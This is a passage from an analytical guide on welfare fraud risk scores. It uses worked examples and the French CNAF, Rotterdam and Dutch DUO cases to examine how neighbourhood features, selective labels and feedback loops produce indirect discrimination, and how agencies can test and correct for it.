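A positive result may also point to a better remedy than changing the score. If the coefficient on the neighbourhood falls to zero because group A makes more mistakes everywhere, the agency should look for the cause of the mistakes. If the cause is letters in a language people can't read, translating them would prevent overpayments that the score can only detect afterwards.

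## Does the area say anything that the person's own file does not?

An area feature can pass the last section's tests for a link with ethnicity and still be unnecessary, because the agency may already hold information about the claimant that predicts overpayments better than the address does. In that case the agency can drop the feature without losing any cases or having to settle whether it is fair. A court would also want evidence on whether the feature is needed, because the justification test depends on whether something less harmful would work as well.

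### One resident and the average

A neighbourhood's average income may not match the income of any household there. If half the households live on €12,000 a year and the other half on €36,000, the average is €24,000.

Suppose overpayments in the worked example are more common in poor neighbourhoods because more claimants there have irregular earnings. People whose pay changes from month to month have to report a new figure each time, and some report it late or get it wrong. Say that 37.5% of claimants in poor neighbourhoods have irregular earnings, against 6.25% elsewhere. In both kinds of neighbourhood, 20% of irregular earners have an overpayment, against 4% of everyone else.

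| | Claimants | Overpayments | Real rate | Area score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor neighbourhood, irregular earnings | 11,250 | 2,250 | 20% | 0.10 |
| Poor neighbourhood, regular earnings | 18,750 | 750 | 4% | 0.10 |
| Other neighbourhood, irregular earnings | 4,375 | 875 | 20% | 0.05 |
| Other neighbourhood, regular earnings | 65,625 | 2,625 | 4% | 0.05 |

These numbers add up to the same 10% and 5% as before, so an agency that looked only at addresses would notice no difference. But the area score ranks 18,750 people in the poor neighbourhoods with a 4% chance of an overpayment above 4,375 people elsewhere with a 20% chance. Most residents of the poor neighbourhoods have regular earnings and are less likely to have an overpayment than the average claimant elsewhere, but an agency using the score would still send investigators to them.

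The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's chances from a group average. The sociologist William Robinson gave the standard example in 1950, using the American census of 1930. States with more immigrants had fewer illiterate people, with a correlation of −0.53. But individual immigrants were slightly more likely than other people to be illiterate, with a correlation of 0.12. They had tended to settle in states where most people could already read.

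### Building the score twice

The agency measures what an area feature adds by building the score with and without it and counting the cases each version finds.

1. Take claims whose outcome the agency knows, ideally from random checks, because files from earlier investigations have problems of their own.
2. Set some of them aside, perhaps a third. Fit both versions on the rest, using the same method and the same other inputs.
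3. Rank the claims set aside under each version, and take from the top the share that the agency can really check. In the worked example that is 5%.
4. Compare the number of cases in the two selections, the money involved, and how many people from each group are in them.

The table shows what the agency in the example would find with its 5,000 checks if the two groups had irregular earnings equally often within each type of neighbourhood.

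| How the agency chooses | Cases found | Checks on group A | A's selection rate divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 325 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Neighbourhood only | 500 | 2,000 | 2.67 |
| Irregular earnings only | 1,000 | 1,600 | 1.88 |
| Irregular earnings, starting with poor neighbourhoods | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2.67 |

A score based on irregular earnings finds twice as many cases as the area score. Adding the neighbourhood to the earnings score finds no more, because irregular earners have the same 20% chance of an overpayment wherever they live. With the earnings score instead of the area score, 1,280 correctly paid people in group A get a check, down from 1,800. Group A still gets more than its share of checks, because 25% of its members have irregular earnings, compared with 13.3% of group B.

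The last row shows an easy mistake. The agency can check only 5,000 of the 15,625 irregular earners with equal scores. If it starts with those in poor neighbourhoods, perhaps because inspectors can fit more visits there into a day, it finds no extra cases and the ratio goes back up to 2.67. People are then selected by address, even though the score contains no area feature.

The comparison needs to use the real number of checks. Developers often report how well a score ranks everybody, and an area feature can improve that ranking without finding any extra cases. Suppose that claimants with regular earnings have an overpayment rate of 6% in poor neighbourhoods and 3.4% elsewhere. The neighbourhood now improves the ranking of 84,375 people, and in a large sample its effect would be statistically significant. But all 5,000 checks go to irregular earners with or without the neighbourhood in the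 score, so the agency still finds 1,000 cases. With 20,000 checks, the agency would check all the irregular earners and some of the others, and the neighbourhood would add about 90 cases.

A small gain may also be luck. Suppose the agency has set aside 4,000 randomly checked files and looks at the 5% that each version of the model scores highest, which is 200 files. The version without the area feature finds 40 fraud cases in its 200, and the version with it finds 44. The two sets of 200 will probably be mostly the same files. If they share 150, the difference of four cases comes from the 50 files that only one version picked and the 50 that only the other did, and chance could easily produce it. The agency can repeat the test with different files set aside, but with only a few thousand files it will struggle to tell a small gain from none.

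How much the area feature adds also depends on what else the agency knows. If an agency doesn't record changes in earnings, adding the neighbourhood would raise its yield from 325 cases to 500, but the feature would only be a poor substitute for earnings information that the agency could ask for. The area may add more for first-time applicants, who have short files, than for people with years of claims, so it makes sense to run the comparison separately for the two groups.

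### When the area does add something

Some causes of overpayments are local and would not show up in any single claimant's file. For example, an office may explain the rules badly, or a dishonest adviser may fill in forms for a whole street.

Patrick Glauner and colleagues (2016) found that local information helped detect non-technical losses, which are electricity that a utility supplies but isn't paid for, largely because of theft. Their paper, *Neighborhood Features Help Detecting Non-Technical Losses in Big Data Sets*, used records of 700,000 customers, 31 million meter readings and 400,000 inspections. They divided the map into grids of different sizes and calculated, for each square, the share of customers the utility had inspected and the share of those inspections in which it found a loss. They trained four kinds of model on these figures and each customer's consumption history, customer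 class and connection type. They found the neighbourhood features useful in samples where the share of losses ranged from 1% to 90%.

This is plausible for electricity, since neighbours can copy a way of tampering with the meter or share an illegal connection. The finding is weaker support for using neighbourhood income to predict benefit fraud. Glauner and colleagues used the results of nearby inspections, not residents' income, and their figures depend on where the inspectors had gone. A utility also knows much less about its customers than a benefit agency does, so area data can add more to its predictions.

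If the area does add information in benefits, the comparison shows how many more cases the agency would find by using it, and how many more checks would fall on group A. Suppose 22% of irregular earners in poor neighbourhoods have an overpayment and 14.9% of those elsewhere, keeping the average for irregular earners at 20%. A score with both inputs sends all 5,000 checks to irregular earners in poor neighbourhoods and finds 1,100 cases, 100 more than a score that ignores the address. It also makes 400 more checks on group A, about 300 of them on people who were receiving the right amount. The agency has to judge whether the extra cases justify those checks. It might also ask why the same kind of claimant makes more mistakes in those places. If the cause is a bad local office, fixing it would be better than investigating its clients.

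### How the French fund dropped the address

In January 2026 the French family benefits fund began using a new score that rates the risk of overpayments and ignores where people live. The national fund, CNAF, designs the score, and 101 local funds (Cafs) use it to help choose which of about 13.8 million households to check.

The older versions apparently did use the neighbourhood. The campaign group La Quadrature du Net obtained copies of two models, from 2010 and 2014, in which CNAF had hidden six and three variable names respectively. The group inferred from CNAF's correspondence that one of the hidden variables was the neighbourhood. The inference is reasonable, though it is less clear how much a poor neighbourhood added to a score.

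The 2026 model estimates the chance that a household has been overpaid by at least €600 over at least six months. Caf says it targets overpayments because 60% of them are still uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. The checks also find underpayments.

CNAF fitted the model, a logistic regression, to 12,000 randomly selected files that inspectors had checked, 6,000 from each of two annual surveys covering October 2021 to March 2023. The inspectors found an overpayment large and long-lasting enough to count in 18% of the files. Logistic regression gives each input a fixed weight that anyone can read, and CNAF will keep the weights unchanged for several years.

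Before it looked at any statistics, CNAF removed some inputs on principle. It kept a sensitive variable only if the benefit rules could explain a link with overpayments, so it removed the address and the claimant's sex. It also removed nationality, although the rules do differ for foreigners. It excluded records of earlier checks and of people's contacts with the fund, such as how often they logged in to its website, which the older models had used.

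CNAF's rule is a different test from measuring what a feature adds to the predictions. A badly run local office could make the address a good predictor, and the address would still fail the rule. Variables for disability benefits passed the rule but then dropped out because they didn't improve the predictions. The French example shows that an agency can do without the address, but Caf's note gives no figure for how many cases a version with the address would have found.

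### What the new model uses instead

The model consists of two submodels. Since March 2025, people on the in-work benefit and the minimum income benefit have received income returns that the fund prefills with data from employers and other agencies. One submodel, with 17 variables, covers the months before that change, and the other, with 11, covers the months after it. Until March 2027, the score combines the two.

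The published weights are odds ratios. The odds of an overpayment are the chance of one divided by the chance of none, so a chance of 18% means odds of 0.22. An odds ratio of 2.7 raises those odds to 0.59, a chance of 37%. Each ratio compares a household with one in a baseline category, such as getting no in-work benefit, when everything else in the model is the same.

| Household's situation | Odds ratio before pre-filled returns | Odds ratio after | Share with a long, large overpayment |
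|---|---|---|---|
| In-work benefit above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 | 42% |
| All benefits together above €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 | 33% |
| Minimum income benefit above €560 a month | 1.8 | not used | 37% |
| Child over 19 at home | 1.5 | 2.1 | 32% |
| Repeatedly corrected the pre-filled income downwards | not used | 2.9 | 48% |
| Income at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4% |
| Legal guardian manages the file | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6% |

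Some of these ratios follow from the choice of target. A household that receives €1,400 a month can easily be overpaid €600, while one that receives €50 a month would have to receive the full amount for a year without being entitled to any of it. A different threshold might have produced different weights, but CNAF told its ethics committee that finding out would mean building a new model.

The invented story about irregular earnings is close to what the French files show. Of households with no income, 15% had a long, large overpayment, compared with 26% of those with an income between 0.6 and 1 times the minimum wage and 46% of those whose self-employment had changed in the last two years. A district full of people with no earnings would have a lower average income than a district of low-paid workers, and probably fewer overpayments. A score that added points for low neighbourhood income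 would then wrongly rank the first district as riskier.

Better information also made one marker of poverty unnecessary. The amount of minimum income benefit raises the score in CNAF's model for the months before pre-filled returns, but CNAF did not need it in the model for the months after. CNAF's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026) reports that recipients accept 96% of the pre-filled returns without asking for a change. An agency considering the neighbourhood as a stand-in for unstable earnings might do better to get the earnings from employers, which prevents some mistakes as well as predicting them.

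### Whether the new model targets the same people

Before the 2026 model existed, La Quadrature du Net had argued that changing the variables would be pointless. It said the decision to look for overpayments settles who gets checked, because the benefits with the most complicated rules go to the poorest people. It argued that the fund could always replace a sensitive variable with an acceptable one and reach the same households. For example, the fund could take the minimum income benefit out of the formula and add a variable for any benefit that requires a quarterly return.

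CNAF's own statistics partly support them. Its analysts compared the households in the top 5% of scores under the new models with those under the previous one, which CNAF designed in 2018 and the local funds began using in late 2019. According to the minutes of CNAF's ethics committee, *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données* (2025), the new model did better in tests on the share of files with a long, large overpayment and on the average sum found. But for most of the groups studied, the committee noticed no great difference in who was over-represented at the top. CNAF agreed, and said this was because the structure of the benefits had hardly changed.

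La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a court brief of 30 January 2026, lists among the groups in question single parents (particularly single mothers), the unemployed, households with an income up to the minimum wage, and households in which one or both partners are foreign. Nationality is not an input to the new model, so other inputs must be producing the result for that last group.

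This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the address. At the time of the brief, the campaigners still had no list of the variables in the 2018 model, so they couldn't tell whether it had used the address.

The best figures concern single parents. CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025) reports that 31% of single-parent households had a long overpayment, against 18% of all households. They accounted for 27% of these overpayments, so they are about 16% of all recipients. Yet they made up 43% of the top 5% of scores under both the 2018 model and the new model for months before pre-filled returns, and 40% under the new model for months after. They made up 49% of the top 1% under the 2018 model.

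Single parents are about twice as likely as other households to have a long overpayment, but they were about five times as likely to be in the top 1% of risk scores. Inspectors check nearly all of that top 1%. Selecting only the extreme end of a ranking will often exaggerate a real difference, because a group with more risk factors on average has many more members with several. The new model has no variable for being a single parent, and its variable for the adults' work status puts 98% of single parents into a catch-all category with an odds ratio of 1. Their high scores presumably come from inputs such as the size of their benefits and their low pay.

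The working group pointed out that checking more households would lower the proportion of single parents among those checked. About half would be single parents if inspectors checked 138,000 households, or 1%, compared with 40–43% if they checked 690,000. However, far more single parents would be checked in the second case.

CNAF answered the charge of indirect discrimination by telling its committee that the variables reflect the rules of each benefit and do not target social groups. It has also argued that income inevitably matters because most of the benefits at risk depend on it, and that the only alternative is to pick files at random. In court, it has added that any method burdens somebody. Households with no income would be checked more often than they are now if inspectors chose files at random or took the households that receive the most money.

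The last of these is CNAF's best argument, because it compares the score with what would replace it. The campaigners reply that CNAF is confusing two uses of income. Using it to calculate a benefit makes nobody worse off, but a household whose low income raises its chance of an inspection is treated worse than its neighbours. CNAF also questions whether its own study of the top 5% is reliable enough to count as evidence, which is harder to accept because the study covered every household that received benefits in 2024.

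CNAF also points out, correctly, that the model is behind fewer than 1% of its checks, but that percentage is a poor measure of the burden. Of the 29.2 million checks in 2025, 27.5 million were automatic comparisons of records, which changed a household's payments by €16 on average. The 83,000 on-site checks changed them by €5,730 on average, and the score triggered 46% of on-site checks in 2024.

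La Quadrature du Net is right that dropping the address leaves most of the targeting in place, but it goes too far in calling debates about particular variables a fool's game. In the worked example, replacing the neighbourhood with irregular earnings doubles the number of cases and cuts the ratio between the groups from 2.67 to 1.88, a real but incomplete improvement for group A. It is not yet known whether anything similar happened in France. CNAF plans to compare the model's results with those of a random draw and of a simple rule that picks the households with the largest payments, and to track where the people it checks live. Tracking is worthwhile even without the address in the model, because inspectors can depart from the ranking and plan home visits to save travel.

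### The case before the Conseil d'État

Fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net, took CNAF to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, on 15 October 2024. They had asked the fund's director to withdraw the score and received no answer, which under French law counted as a refusal from 16 September. By January 2026 the case had 25 organisations behind it, including trade unions and European digital rights groups, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026). The Défenseur des droits, the French ombudsman, had sent the court an opinion supporting the discrimination claim. The coalition wants the judges to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

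CNAF published the code of its new model on 15 January 2026. The coalition then also asked that, if the judges let the old decision stand, they strike down the scoring system from 1 January 2026, when the new model came in.

The parties also dispute whether the score is in effect an automated decision, as the Court of Justice found the credit score to be in the German case. CNAF says that inspectors don't see the scores, but the list they work from is sorted by score. The working group's figures support both sides. Inspectors check almost everyone in the top 1%, but 37% of files scoring 0.9 or more under the 2018 model went a year without a check.

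A ruling against CNAF could affect much more than area features. An agency that stops using addresses will usually rely on income and benefit history instead, and the coalition argues that using those is also unlawful when they raise the chance of a check. If the judges agreed, French agencies might have to rely much more on random checks and concrete signs of error. Some members of the Assemblée nationale have proposed an amendment that would require random selection, regardless of family situation, income or benefits, when no information points to fraud.

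The coalition expected a public hearing in the spring of 2026. Anyone who plans to copy the French model should first check whether the Conseil d'État has ruled in case 498440, and on which variables.

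## When past investigations make an area look risky

France's family benefits fund fitted its new score to files drawn at random. Most agencies have only the files of people someone had a reason to check, and nobody knows how many of the other claimants were overpaid. A score fitted to such files partly reflects where investigators have looked. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome the score is fitted to, such as "overpaid" or "correctly paid".

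### How equal areas come to look unequal

Suppose that in the worked example 6.5% of claimants are overpaid in every neighbourhood. Over the past few years the agency has checked 20% of claimants in poor neighbourhoods and 5% elsewhere, perhaps because a former manager was sure that fraud was more common in poor areas.

| | Poor neighbourhoods | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 30,000 | 70,000 |
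| Checked | 6,000 (20%) | 3,500 (5%) |
| Overpayments found | 390 | 228 |
| Found, as a share of all claimants | 1.3% | 0.325% |
| Found, as a share of checks | 6.5% | 6.5% |

If investigators check people in poor neighbourhoods four times as often as people elsewhere, and find overpayments in the same share of checks, poor neighbourhoods will have four times the rate of recorded overpayments. A developer who counts everyone without a recorded overpayment as correctly paid will then conclude that poor neighbourhoods are four times as risky. More data collected the same way would show the same gap with greater statistical confidence.

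Leaving out the people nobody checked closes the gap, as the last row shows, but only because the agency picked people at random within each kind of neighbourhood, which real agencies rarely do. Suppose half the checks in poor neighbourhoods followed tips, and 600 of the 3,000 people checked this way (20%) were overpaid. That leaves 1,350 overpayments among the other 27,000 residents, or 5%, so 3,000 random checks on them find 150. The agency now finds an overpayment in 12.5% of its checks in poor neighbourhoods and 6.5% elsewhere, although the true rates are still equal. If the tips had been about people elsewhere, those neighbourhoods would have looked riskier, so the distortion in old files can go in either direction, depending on how investigators chose people in each place.

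### How retraining keeps the gap alive

The agency uses the score to choose its next checks, then uses the results to build the next version of the score. Suppose it divides the coming year's 5,000 checks in proportion to the overpayments on record. Poor neighbourhoods get 63% of the checks, though only 30% of claimants live there. The checks find about 205 overpayments there and 120 elsewhere, the same 63% to 37% split as in the existing records. People in poor neighbourhoods remain four times as likely to be checked as people elsewhere, and the agency could continue for decades without discovering that the overpayment rates are equal.

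The gap grows if the agency works down a ranking instead. All 5,000 checks then go to poor neighbourhoods and find another 325 cases. When the developer refits the score on all the recorded cases, poor neighbourhoods look more than seven times as risky as the rest.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed this process for software that sends police patrols to places with many recorded crimes. They modelled it as a jar with a red ball for each recorded crime in one area and a black ball for each one in another. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball determines which area the patrol visits. The ball then goes back in the jar, along with another of the same colour if the patrol finds a crime. If the areas have equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and early luck. If the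 rates differ even slightly, nearly all patrols eventually go to the area with the higher rate. This happens even when patrols find a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated patrols with data from Oakland, California. They compared two areas, one with 609 recorded drug crimes, the most of any area, and one with 7. Judging by estimates of actual drug use, the first should have received 61% of the patrols, but in the simulation it ended up with all of them.

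The policing model counts only the crimes that patrols found, not the visits that found nothing. A benefit agency usually records its unsuccessful checks too, so it can use each area's hit rate, the share of checks that find an overpayment. If the agency overestimates an area's risk, the extra checks there will tend to bring the estimate down to the true rate. An underestimate may never be corrected, because the agency makes few or no further checks there. For example, if the true rate in a small village is 6.5%, there is about a one in four chance that 20 checks will all find nothing. The score then ranks the village last, nobody checks there again, and the estimate stays at zero.

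The loop is also weaker when some information arrives whether or not anyone checks. In policing, residents report some crimes themselves. Suppose patrols find crimes on 10% of visits to one area and 5% of visits to another. If reports count as much as the crimes that patrols find, the formula in the policing study gives the first area 73% of the patrols, close to its 67% share of crime. Without reports, the first area would get all the patrols. A benefit agency has a similar source of information when employers send it pay records for every claimant. Tips are a poorer equivalent, because people in some neighbourhoods may be quicker to report each other.

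### Mistakes recorded as fraud

A label can also misstate what a check found. Suppose the original overpayment rates of 10% in poor neighbourhoods and 5% elsewhere still apply, and 1% of claimants everywhere commit fraud. The other overpayments are honest mistakes, which affect 9% of people in poor neighbourhoods and 4% elsewhere. If the agency records every overpayment as fraud, its score will rate people in poor neighbourhoods as twice as likely to commit fraud, even though the fraud rate is the same everywhere.

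This also affects what happens after a check. About one in ten overpayments found in poor neighbourhoods is fraud, compared with one in five elsewhere. If a high score makes investigators suspicious, their suspicion is more often unfair in poor neighbourhoods, where the score encourages it most. In France, Caf reports that it classified the case as fraud after only 7% of the checks that the score triggered in 2024.

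Fitting the score to proven fraud alone would not necessarily be better. Proving fraud requires officials to judge intent, and they may give some claimants the benefit of the doubt more readily than others. There would also be few cases. It is more practical to describe the score as predicting overpayments, and to impose no penalties until someone has looked at the evidence of intent.

### Rotterdam's welfare model

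Between 2017 and 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a score to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and it typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 with the highest scores. Some had to show bank statements, and others had investigators count the toothbrushes in their homes. Outsiders know more about this score than about almost any other because the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model. The city also accidentally gave them the data behind it in the code of some charts. They published their findings in 2023.

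According to *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, the model had 315 inputs, including age, sex, about 20 inputs on language, and caseworkers' comments on matters such as physical appearance. Nine inputs represented districts of the city, each set to 1 if a person lived there and 0 if not. The model combined 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, so the effect of living in a district could depend on a person's age or number of flatmates.

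According to the city's own draft account, Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the developers used only cases of people whom the city had already investigated, almost always because of a signal such as a tip or a report of wages. Between 50% and 60% of these people had an overpayment, compared with 10% to 25% in earlier random samples. Some investigations had a theme, such as all young men on welfare in a particular neighbourhood. One campaign, "1.000 op Zuid" (1,000 in the south), checked 912 people.

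A high share of positive cases needn't spoil a ranking, because it may raise everyone's score alike. The bigger problem is that the city chose people from different groups for investigation in different ways. Braun and colleagues found only 52 people under 27 in the data, while a representative sample would have had about 880. Yet age was the most important input, and young people scored higher. A district with few investigated residents could get an equally unreliable score.

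The way the developers handled repeat investigations made this worse. If the city had investigated someone several times, the developers used the first investigation that found something. At a true rate of 6.5% per check, a person checked five times would have a 29% chance of entering the data as a positive case, compared with 6.5% for a person checked once. A district where investigators returned every year would therefore look riskier than one they had visited once.

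The developers knew the data were skewed. They compared the people in the data with all recipients and found significant differences in 327 of 436 characteristics. Most of the largest differences were in how much contact people had had with the city. The developers judged most of the differences too small to matter and proceeded. In a pilot in 2017, every high scorer they checked already appeared in the city's fraud records, compared with 31% of a randomly chosen group. The project team warned that a self-reinforcing loop could develop and suggested a separate model for people with no history of fraud. The city continued to retrain the model every year.

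The pilot gave some evidence that the score worked. Investigators checked 151 high scorers and 101 randomly chosen people without knowing which group each person was in. They stopped benefits or demanded money back for 40.4% of the high scorers and 30.7% of the random group, a gap that could be chance. They stopped benefits altogether for 22.5% of the high scorers and 8.9% of the random group, which is hard to explain by chance. But a positive case in the data could be any repayment, stoppage or adjustment, because the developers couldn't always establish intent. FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a trade union and a civil rights group, complained in a letter to councillors that such profiling mostly finds mistakes. They wanted the city to help people with poor literacy fill in their forms instead of putting them on a risk list.

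The reporters first compared the scores of real groups in the data, such as men and women. Then they made copies of the whole file, changed one characteristic for everybody, and counted how many people scored above the cutoff for the top 10% of the original file. When everyone's Dutch was set to poor, 2.2 times as many people scored above the cutoff as when it was set to good. Making everyone a woman instead of a man raised the number by a quarter.

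To test the effect of address, the reporters changed everyone's record to show them living with three flatmates in Delfshaven, a district where nearly 70% of residents have a migrant background. This produced higher scores than living alone in a district with fewer migrants. When they added poor Dutch and related traits, about 16% of the people in the file scored above the threshold. The profile changes several things at once, so it doesn't show how much Delfshaven added by itself. The reporters also couldn't tell whether the higher scores were accurate, because the city withheld the outcomes of its investigations and they didn't know which people it had picked at random. The experiments show that the model treated otherwise identical people differently because of traits linked to ethnicity. Past targeting of certain districts is a plausible cause, given how the city chose its cases, but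 the experiments don't establish it.

*Gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 report by the city's Court of Audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had already warned that the model could produce biased results, for example by using low literacy as a proxy variable, and that the city had done too little to prevent this. Recipients also could not see what part the model had played in their selection. The city accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations and put the model on hold in mid-2021. It told the reporters that it had changed the inputs four times and could not remove the bias. The model's code had contained a test for whether it over-selected people by sex, age, district or relationship status, but the city had never used the test.

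Rotterdam has since set up rules for risky algorithms, a public register and, under the plan in Gemeente Rotterdam (2021), an advisory board. In a 2024 follow-up, the Court of Audit still found the rules vague and said that elected politicians, not officials, should decide which risks are acceptable. Gemeente.nu, a Dutch news site for local government, reported those findings and remarked that the developers should have used data on all recipients. But an agency doesn't know the outcome for recipients who have never been checked, so the closest it can get is to check a random sample.

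### How many random checks it takes

The number of random checks needed to estimate a rate depends on the precision the agency wants:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Here p is the expected rate and m is the margin of error at 95% confidence. For a rate of 6.5% and a margin of one percentage point, n is about 2,300. In an area with only N claimants, the agency needs a smaller sample, n / (1 + (n − 1)/N), because the sample includes a large share of the claimants.

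| What the agency wants to know | Random checks |
|---|---|
| Whether poor neighbourhoods (10%) differ from the rest (5%) | About 430 in each |
| The rate among all claimants, to within 1 point | 2,300 |
| The rate on one estate of 2,000 claimants, to within 2 points | 450 |
| The same estate, to within 1 point | 1,080 |
| The rates in 50 neighbourhoods of 2,000 claimants, each to within 2 points | 22,600 |

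With the figures in the first row, the agency has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. An agency can therefore test whether a broad area feature is justified, but a reliable map of small neighbourhoods would take all its checks for more than four years. It can combine several years of results or group similar neighbourhoods, but grouping assumes they are alike, which may be what is in dispute.

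At a rate of 6.5%, a thousand random checks find 65 overpayments, while a thousand checks chosen by the earnings score from the previous section would find 200. With random checks, the agency finds 135 fewer overpayments and checks 135 more people whose payments were correct.

Random checks also measure only what investigators find, so their results are comparable only if the method stays the same. Rotterdam's investigators found something in 24% of a citywide random sample from 2015. They later began random checks in the area covered by a national programme for the poor south of the city, and found something in 16% of the first 1,000. The lower rate doesn't fit the assumption that poor districts are riskier, but the years differed, investigators' habits may have too, and the simplest cases may have finished first. The developers then kept 500 of the southern results for testing and added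 the rest to the training data. Mixing a random sample from one part of the city with tip-driven cases from the whole city could make that part look safer than it is.

### Correcting the old files

An agency with too few random checks can give less weight to cases from places it checked often. Survey statisticians have used this method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, since 1952. Each overpayment counts as one divided by the person's chance of being checked. In this section's opening example, a case in a poor neighbourhood counts as 1/0.20, or 5, and a case elsewhere as 1/0.05, or 20. The 390 cases in poor neighbourhoods then represent 1,950, and the 228 elsewhere represent about 4,550, which gives the true rate of 6.5% in both areas.

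Ensign and colleagues' version leaves out records instead. If 90% of patrols go to one of two areas, the police drop the records of 90% of the crimes that patrols find there and 10% of those they find in the other. In the Oakland simulation, this brought the patrols close to the correct shares. Since the method changes only the input data, a council could use it with a supplier's secret model. But it discards most of the cases the agency finds.

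The agency has to know why it checked each person. In the earlier example with tips, using the overall 20% chance of a check would still give poor neighbourhoods a rate of 12.5%. If the agency had followed up every tip and recorded which checks came from tips, it could count each of the 600 cases found through tips once. It checked 3,000 of the other 27,000 people at random, so it would count each of the 150 cases found by random checks nine times. That gives 1,950 cases, or 6.5%. Rotterdam couldn't have done this for all its old files, because staff had selected people by filtering spreadsheets by hand and the project team couldn't reproduce the criteria.

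Weighting fails where the chance of a check was zero, and it is unreliable where the chance was tiny. If investigators checked 10 of an estate's 2,000 claimants, each person checked stands for 200, and each fraud case found raises the estimated rate by 10 percentage points. Weighting also can't correct for differences in thoroughness. If people in poor neighbourhoods get home visits and everyone else gets letters, investigators will find more fraud in poor neighbourhoods even if the true rates are equal.

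### Freezing the score between revisions

The French fund keeps its model unchanged for several years, so the results of its checks can't alter the weights. This also means the model gets out of date. In 2025 the fund was still using its previous model, based on data from October 2015 to March 2017, although the rules for the in-work benefit had changed in 2019 and those for housing aid in 2021.

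Freezing a score breaks the loop only if the next version uses fresh random files. A frozen score with an area feature keeps sending investigators to the same streets, and if the developer builds the next version from those checks, the loop resumes. Freezing also preserves any flaws in the original data. If Rotterdam had frozen its first model instead of retraining it every year, it would have kept the model's own selections out of the training files, but the score would still have been built on tips and themed investigations.

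## Measuring disparity without records of ethnicity

An agency can't work out how often it checks people from each ethnic group unless it knows claimants' ethnicity, and most agencies don't record it. European data protection law restricts such records, and many claimants wouldn't want a fraud department to hold them. An auditor has to get the information from a statistics office that holds it, estimate it from names and addresses, or ask the claimants.

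### Home visits to Dutch students

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant, and some claim it while still living at home. Until June 2023 the student finance agency, DUO, chose whom to visit in two steps. A risk profile first gave each student between 0 and 180 points. Vocational students got more points than university students, younger students more than older ones, and students registered near their parents more than those who had moved far away. DUO's staff then worked down from the highest score, for example skipping student houses and care homes and picking students registered with relatives.

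Distance to the parents describes two addresses rather than a neighbourhood, but it causes the same problem as an area feature. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), a letter from the education minister to parliament, notes that the children of Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents live closer to their parents on average than children whose parents have no migration background. The profile never included nationality or origin.

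Journalists reported in June 2023 that DUO was checking students with a migration background strikingly often. The minister switched to random checks at once and hired the consultancy PwC to investigate. PwC had no data on students' origins, so it used their neighbourhoods instead, as its report *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) explains. It divided the chance of selection for students from neighbourhoods where few residents had a migration background by the chance for students from neighbourhoods where many did. A result below 80% counted as bias, a threshold that American government agencies have used since 1978.

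PwC found it likely that DUO had checked students from the first kind of neighbourhood more often than their risk points justified. On that basis the minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, concluded in March 2024 that DUO's selection had been indirect discrimination, and apologised.

If officials pick members of a minority more often than other residents of the same neighbourhood, a comparison of neighbourhood averages will hardly show it. That seems to have happened at DUO.

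### What the statistics office could see

DUO next asked Statistics Netherlands (CBS), which has records of where residents and their parents were born, to link them to DUO's records. CBS did the matching in a secure environment and returned only totals for 1,401 groups of students, without revealing any individual student's origin to DUO or its auditors. CBS rounded every number to the nearest ten and published nothing about groups of fewer than ten people.

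Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that tests algorithms, used the totals to follow students through each step. Its main category was students with a non-European migration background, meaning that the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe. The figures below, from its *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), are for 2014.

| Step | Students | Share with a non-European background | Their chance compared with students of Dutch origin |
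|---|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% | |
| Rated high risk by the profile | 42,800 | 36.0% | 2.0 times |
| Picked for a visit | 2,810 | 63.2% | 6.2 times |
| Visited, nothing found | 1,570 | 45.5% | 3.0 times |
| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% | not given |

Most of the disparity arose after the profile had scored the students. Among students rated high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be picked as those of Dutch origin. An audit of the score alone would have shown a ratio of only 2.0. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. It suggested that their instructions, such as the rule about skipping student houses, may have been responsible, but it didn't investigate the cause.

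The table also implies that visits to students with a non-European background found misuse about 60% of the time, compared with about one time in six for everyone else. Algorithm Audit's summary omits this difference. It attributes the 86.3% largely to excessive checking, but extra visits alone don't raise the share of visits that find misuse. Misuse may have been more common among the students picked from this group, or the visitors may have judged them more harshly on the same evidence. Algorithm Audit says its data can't settle either question, partly because DUO's random samples were too small.

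Those random samples, from 2014 and 2017, gave no adequate support for using age or type of education to predict misuse. Distance had some predictive value, but only within certain bands and only for students in higher education. DUO was therefore burdening a minority with a profile it couldn't show to be accurate, so the profile failed the justification test.

### The bill

On 29 October 2024 a court in Overijssel annulled one of DUO's decisions because the only evidence came from a visit that followed discriminatory selection. Two weeks later, in another letter under the same title, the Ministerie van OCW announced that DUO would cancel every fine and repayment demand that had resulted from the old selection method since 2012. The ministry expected this to affect about 10,000 students and to cost over €47 million, plus €14 million to carry it out.

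The Dutch data protection authority also found the algorithm unlawful, according to the trade magazine Computable, because nothing objective justified the three criteria.

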